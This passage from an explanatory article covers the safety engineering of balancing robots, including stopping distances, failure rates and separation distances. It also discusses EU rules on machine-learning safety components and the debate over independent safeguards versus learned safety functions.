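where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. With the weight at 0.9 metres, the distance is 30 centimetres at a speed of 1 metre per second and 61 centimetres at 2. If the foot lands too close, the robot topples forward over it. Stopping in mid-stride therefore usually takes at least one more well-placed step, and the robot needs power, sensors and a working balance controller to take it.

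A safe stop then means stepping, widening the stance, crouching and sitting before disconnecting the motors. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that automation teams must define approved exit states for autonomous robots, so that withdrawing a robot's permission to act triggers the right response.

Designers usually build safety circuits so that a fault, such as a broken cable, stops the machine. A robot that has to sit down to stop safely needs its battery, drives, sensors and leg motors to keep working. If each of twelve leg joints fails once per 100,000 hours and any such failure makes the robot fall, it falls about once per 8,300 hours from this cause alone, which is too often to meet even level a.

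Distance can protect people where the stop is uncertain. If the robot needs 3 seconds to sit and a person approaches at 1.6 metres per second, a scanner has to trigger the stop at a distance of 4.8 metres plus however far the robot could reach if it fell. This works in a fenced warehouse aisle, but in a kitchen people would be within that distance so often that the robot would spend most of the day sitting.

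### What European law requires of learned safety functions

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive. It requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour is fully or partially self-evolving through machine learning. According to the text quoted by IBF Solutions, a firm that advises on European product rules, the manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards that are foreseeable at the time of sale and arise from the way that behaviour is intended to evolve. The assessment must also establish the limits of the safety functions. While learning, the machine may not change its settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard.

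The law requires manufacturers to set limits in advance, but only for hazards they can foresee. A gear weakness that no reasonable analysis would have found is not covered until somebody discovers it.

"Self-evolving" could be read to include any trained network, because its behaviour evolved during training, or only systems that go on learning after the sale. A manufacturer with a frozen policy has reason to prefer the narrower reading, which may exempt it from the outside assessment, but relying on that reading is a legal risk.

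A second law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, exempts machinery from the direct application of most of the AI Act's high-risk rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, requires the European Commission to add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that a manufacturer then needs, in principle, one conformity assessment instead of two.

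That leaves about a year and a half in which the Machinery Regulation applies without the added AI requirements, although its own rules on self-evolving behaviour still apply. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* criticises the change because AI is taking over a growing number of functions on which workers' lives depend.

The Omnibus also clarifies that AI counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, but not if it serves solely to optimise performance. A walking policy that keeps motors cool would probably still count as a safety component if its failure could drop a 35-kilogram robot onto somebody's foot, even if the developer described it as performance optimisation.

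### Whether learned components should carry safety functions

Michael Bearman argues in *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (EHS Today, 2026) that safety functions belong in systems independent of the AI that steers the robots. As with the Simplex design, developers can then retrain the policy without changing the safety system, whose performance level remains valid as long as its parts and task stay the same.

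The opposing view is that evidence can justify relying on a learned component for safety. Intertek's *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out* urges manufacturers to build a "defensible safety case" for AI-enabled machinery, meaning a documented, evidence-based argument that the machine is safe. Cass's call for proof of continuous learning is consistent with this view. Intertek sells certification and iMerit sells data services, so both companies have a commercial interest. But the European rules presuppose that AI can serve as a safety component, and some functions are hard to provide without learning. No simple sensor reliably recognises a person lying half-hidden behind a box. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, imagine a care-home robot whose own planner detects hazards and selects the safest course of action. Bearman's rule would still let the planner do this, but nobody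 could rely on it for the residents' safety.

When engineers know a limit and can measure it, an independent safeguard is the better choice. A fuse costs little, works with every policy and needs no recorded failures. Independence is harder to achieve in balancing robots because stopping may itself depend on a learned controller. A separate, simpler controller for sitting down would help, though it would still use the same legs and battery as the policy.

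Independent safety channels do not help to find an unknown limit. Suppose a robot has two monitored channels, rated level d, that cut in at 1,000 watts. Even if both work perfectly, its knee gear can still crack under a landing load that nobody has listed. A learned filter calibrated on 999 drive trips would do no better, because none of its recorded failures involved a gear.

An independent system can limit the consequences of a failure, whatever its cause. A barrier that keeps people out of falling distance protects them equally from a cracked gear, a brownout and a bad policy. It does not protect the robot, and it won't work for a robot that has to lift a patient out of bed. But robots can work through their three million hours behind such a barrier, where an unsuspected limit will break a gearbox instead of injuring someone.
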